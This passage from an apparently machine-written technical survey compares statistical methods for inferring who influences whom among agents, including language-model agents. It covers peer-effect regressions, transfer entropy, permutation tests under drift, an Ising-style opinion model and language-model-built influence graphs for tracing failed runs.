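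The method can work with short records. In de Paula and colleagues' simulations with 30 to 70 agents, it left out over 95% of the absent links after only five periods. After 25 periods, it found at least 85% of the strong links (those with weights above 0.3). In a simulated high-school friendship network, it missed links with weights below 0.25 even after 150 periods. It needs so little data because it assumes that effects add up and that all agents share the same three coefficients. The estimation also penalises every link, which suits networks with few links.

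de Paula and colleagues applied the method to taxes in 48 US states from 1962 to 2015. Researchers had usually assumed that states compete with their geographic neighbours. The estimated network had fewer links than the map of neighbours and included states that don't share a border. Nobody knows the true network, so this is not a test of accuracy, but it does show how much can depend on an assumed one.

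For Agent 1, the method would give separate weights for Agents 2 and 3. Unlike the two-channel model, it allows any two peers to have unequal influence. However, its distinction between $\rho$ and $\gamma$ is the long-standing one between endogenous and contextual effects, and does not involve consideration.

#### Many groups, each seen once

Some operators have thousands of short-lived teams instead of one team with a long history. Lewbel, Qu and Tang (2023), in *Social Networks with Unobserved Links*, estimate a similar model from many small groups, each observed only once. They recover the average strength of peer effects, but not who influences whom. Using data on Tennessee schoolchildren, they estimated that when the average score of a pupil's friends rises by one point, the pupil's own score rises by 0.85 points in small classes and 0.92 in large ones.

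The method assumes that the links are unrelated to the characteristics used in the analysis, and this assumption fails if similar agents tend to work together. It also needs exclusion restrictions, which can come from having one characteristic that affects only the individual and another that affects only the individual's friends. Lewbel and colleagues call the second kind unusual, and also allow restrictions based on comparing different kinds of groups, such as small and large classes.

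#### Weak instruments and unequal attention

An analyst who already knows the network can use the characteristics of friends of friends as instruments, as the Chirper study did. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (Canen and Chadha, 2026) shows that these instruments can fail in both very sparse and dense networks. Hardly anyone in a very sparse network has friends of friends, and in a dense network they are mostly the same agents as the friends. A team in which everyone reads one supplier page is likely to be a dense network. If its members also weight one another equally, the method of de Paula and colleagues fails too.

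When instruments are weak, Canen and Chadha recommend the Anderson–Rubin test. For each of many possible values of the peer effect, the analyst subtracts the implied influence of peers from the agents' behaviour and checks whether the remainder is related to the instrument. The confidence interval contains every value that leaves no detectable relation. When Canen and Chadha applied the test to a study of alliances and enmities in the Second Congo War, the intervals became much wider and included zero. The test would also suit the weeks in which the Chirper study's instrument was weak.

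Linear models usually assume that agents respond to an average of their peers. Tchuente (2026), in *Who Matters to Whom?*, considers agents that respond mainly to their highest or lowest peer, using a formula that covers all three cases:

$$N_i=\Bigl(\sum_j g_{ij}\,a_j^{\,b}\Bigr)^{1/b}$$

Here $a_j$ is what peer $j$ does and $g_{ij}$ is its weight. When $b=1$, the benchmark $N_i$ is the average. It approaches the highest peer action as $b$ grows, and the lowest as $b$ becomes very negative. Suppose two equally weighted peers place two and eight orders. With $b=3$, a small increase by the busier peer moves the benchmark 16 times as much as the same increase by the other. If the two peers swapped order counts, their influence would swap too, so no fixed set of link weights can represent this pattern. Tchuente uses these changing weights to construct new instruments for cases where the usual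 ones are weak, but again takes the network as known.

### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy measures how much one agent's past improves predictions of another agent's next choice, beyond what the second agent's own past already predicts:

$$T_{j\to i}=\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{p(y_{i,t+1}\mid y_{i,t},\,y_{j,t})}{p(y_{i,t+1}\mid y_{i,t})}\right]$$

The result is in bits and is zero if agent $j$'s past adds no information. The measure needs no outside characteristic and doesn't assume that effects are additive.

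Suppose Agent 1 makes half its decisions with everyone else on the default, and half with Agent 2 alone on supplier 1. In the basic model, Agent 1's own last choice doesn't affect its next one, so only Agent 2's choice can improve the prediction of what Agent 1 does next, by about 0.14 bits. The same calculation gives about 0.19 bits for Agent 3 and zero for Agent 4. These figures identify the right peers, but they don't show that Agent 2 acts through one channel and Agent 3 through two. They also can't be negative, so imitation and avoidance may get the same score.

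This calculation holds the other agents' choices fixed, as step 1 of the two-channel method does. Leaving those choices out can make indirect influence look like a direct link, or hide influence. For example, suppose an agent buys from supplier 1 when exactly one of two peers uses it, and never otherwise. If each peer independently uses it half the time, neither peer's choice alone predicts the purchase, even though the two choices together determine it.

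Synergy is information that is available only from several sources together. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for it in groups of ten agents that guessed numbers and tried to make the total match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low, so any influence between them had to pass through that feedback. Riedl found synergy whether or not the agents had personas or instructions to think about one another, but made no causal claim beyond the order of events.

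#### Measuring influence in text

Messages rarely repeat word for word, so an analyst can't estimate their probabilities by counting. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, get the probabilities from a language model instead. Their measure for a source $Y$ and a target $X$ is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log p(X\mid X^-,Y^-,Z^-)-\log p(X\mid X^-,Z^-)\bigr]$$

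where $X^-$, $Y^-$ and $Z^-$ are the earlier messages of the target, the source and everyone else. They score the target's next message with the whole conversation available, then block its access to the source's messages and score it again. Other people's replies to the source remain available, which helps to isolate direct influence.

Goodall and colleagues tested this on 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The persuader's messages improved predictions of the other person's messages by 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 0.05 in the other direction. But a reply can become more predictable without anyone changing their mind. Asking "How much would you like to give?" makes a number more likely in the reply, whatever the other person had already decided. Personal stories and appeals to credibility lowered the score,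 but Goodall and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean these techniques failed to persuade. For purchasing agents, an analyst should therefore score the logged orders as well as the messages.

*CASPIAN* calculates a similar quantity separately for four routes: communication, shared memory, tools and execution. For each pair of agents that the system's design allows to interact, it compares short numerical summaries of the source's and target's activity on a route, after accounting for a running average of the target's past. It counts a source as influential if its activity helps to predict the target's later behaviour. The formula doesn't account for other agents' activity, so two agents could appear linked when a third is driving both.

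A score for the tool route might be evidence that a peer affects what an agent's search returns, but it would not be conclusive, because a tool's output can also contain a colleague's recommendation.

#### When the usual test fails

Estimates of transfer entropy from a finite log are rarely exactly zero, so analysts need to know how large an estimate chance alone could produce. They usually shuffle the source's record many times, recalculate the estimate each time, and report influence if the real estimate is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

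This test fails badly when both agents' behaviour drifts. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applied it to pairs of simulated learners from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. All the learners experimented less as training went on. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it was 100% in one game and 99.95% in another. Shuffling removed the trend from the source's record, so the real records, which both had trends, almost always looked more closely related than the shuffled ones.

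Shuffling only within short blocks of time preserves most of the trend, and it reduced the false-positive rates to 5.25% and 5.50%. Shifting the whole record in time, another common approach, barely helped, with rates of 100% and 98.2%. The block method was less successful with four learners in a game, where its false-positive rate was 9.80%, and it can miss real influence that builds up slowly.

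Riedl used time shifts as one of the main checks on the guessing game, but agents' guesses may drift as they approach a target. A further check, which removed time trends and shuffled the data in blocks, therefore supports Riedl's findings better than the time shifts do. In deployed agents, growing notes, changing prices or a gradual rollout of new instructions could cause drift.

### A statistical-physics model of opinions

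*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical physics to predict how a whole group will behave. The researchers simulated over 10,000 communities of language-model agents, most with 32 members, which answered maths questions or responded to political statements. Each agent held one of two opinions, exchanged messages with its connections for eight rounds, and could change its opinion in each round. The researchers labelled every connection as friendly or unfriendly.

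El and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. An equivalent form of their update rule is

$$P(s_i=+1)=\sigma\Bigl(a\sum_{\text{friendly }j}s_j+b\sum_{\text{unfriendly }j}s_j+g_i\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}$$

The two opinions are $+1$ and $-1$. The number $a$ is the pull of a friendly connection, $b$ is the pull of an unfriendly one (negative if it repels), and $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers predict from its persona and the question.

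This short formula predicts the next round well. Agents seldom change their minds, so El and colleagues averaged the accuracy over changes and non-changes towards each opinion. On this measure, a rule that always predicts no change scores 50%. The formula scored between 75% and 86% across four models and both kinds of question. Who is connected to whom evidently matters, because for GPT-4o-mini agents responding to political statements, the formula scored 86.0%, while a rule that used the group's average opinion instead of the network scored 57.9%.

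Predictions of all eight rounds from the starting opinions were less accurate, at 61% to 77%. In one comparison, the rule beat the group-average rule by only 0.1 percentage points. In a community of 64 agents split between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rule predicted the next round with about 80% accuracy on each kind of question.

El and colleagues gave their model the communication network rather than trying to infer it. An analyst could adapt the model to infer the network by giving every possible peer its own coefficient, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression for each agent. With several suppliers, each regression would need a coefficient for each combination of peer and supplier.

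For Agent 1, such a regression would identify Agents 2 and 3 as influences, but it could predict well while misrepresenting how they act. Suppose the analyst fits it to decisions in which at most one peer has left the default. When both peers are on supplier 1, the regression predicts that Agent 1 picks that supplier with probability 0.939, close to the true 0.944. Yet it treats both peers as adding to the supplier's score, which Agent 2 does not do. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence about the channel. The error becomes obvious only when the peers use different suppliers. With Agent 2 on supplier 1 and Agent 3 on supplier 2, the regression predicts 0.395, while the true probability is 0.280.

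### Graphs that a language model draws from a trace

A language model can also read the full log of a run and infer the influence links. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find the step where a failed run first went wrong.

One model groups the logged steps into actions and links two actions when the later one reused the earlier one's work in a way connected to the failure. It labels each link with what the later action reused and how this caused trouble. A second stage checks the resulting graph against the log and corrects it. Another agent then starts from a suspicious action and follows the links backwards, consulting the original log as it goes.

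Bakish and colleagues tested the system on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and step. Results for Anthropic's Opus 5 were:

| Runs | Input | Correct step | Correct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated systems | Raw log | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Automatically generated systems | Influence graph and log | 55.2% | 71.2% |
| Hand-built systems | Raw log | 22.4% | 50.0% |
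| Hand-built systems | Influence graph and log | 29.3% | 63.8% |

The graph helps, although in the automatically generated systems it leads to the correct agent in only five more of 125 runs. These figures measure whether the method identifies the agent at fault. Bakish and colleagues had no reference graphs, so they could not check whether the links were correct.

A link in such a graph also describes a single run. In the earlier word problem about painting rooms, a model could reasonably link the Programming Expert's answer to the Mathematical Analyst's, although the rerun suggests that the Expert didn't need the Analyst's answer.

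In the purchasing example, the model might read that Agent 1 "hadn't heard of supplier 1" before Agent 2's message and label the link on that basis. Of the four approaches, only this one could suggest a channel of influence, and it could do so after a single purchase. But it relies on Agent 1's account of its own decision, and replaying the decision without the message would be a better test.

### When the two-channel model is worth the data

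An operator often needs only a list of links. Hiding a peer's choices from an agent removes the peer's influence through both channels, so an operator who plans to do that doesn't need to separate the channels. Step 1 of the two-channel method or transfer entropy would be enough. In the earlier simulations, finding an agent's peers also took far fewer logged decisions than finding their channels.

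Simpler methods can also answer other questions. Logistic regression can often predict an agent's next choice in familiar conditions. If an operator can vary discounts or workloads at random, a linear model can recover strong links from a short record despite hidden price changes. A single failed run has too little data for any of the statistical methods, but a graph built by reading its trace gives an engineer a starting point.

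If the system records every shortlist and the agent reads all of it, an analyst does not need the two-channel model, even when the channel matters. One ordinary regression can estimate how a peer's choice affects which suppliers reach the shortlist, and another can estimate how it affects the purchase from a given shortlist. Neither regression requires the agent to have a single-channel peer.

The two-channel model is most useful when the log contains only choices and the operator wants to predict the effect of changing the menu or the search. In the earlier example, it correctly predicted how often Agent 1 would choose supplier 1 if the company dropped supplier 2. A standard logit model, which assumes Agent 1 always considers every supplier, would overestimate that frequency.
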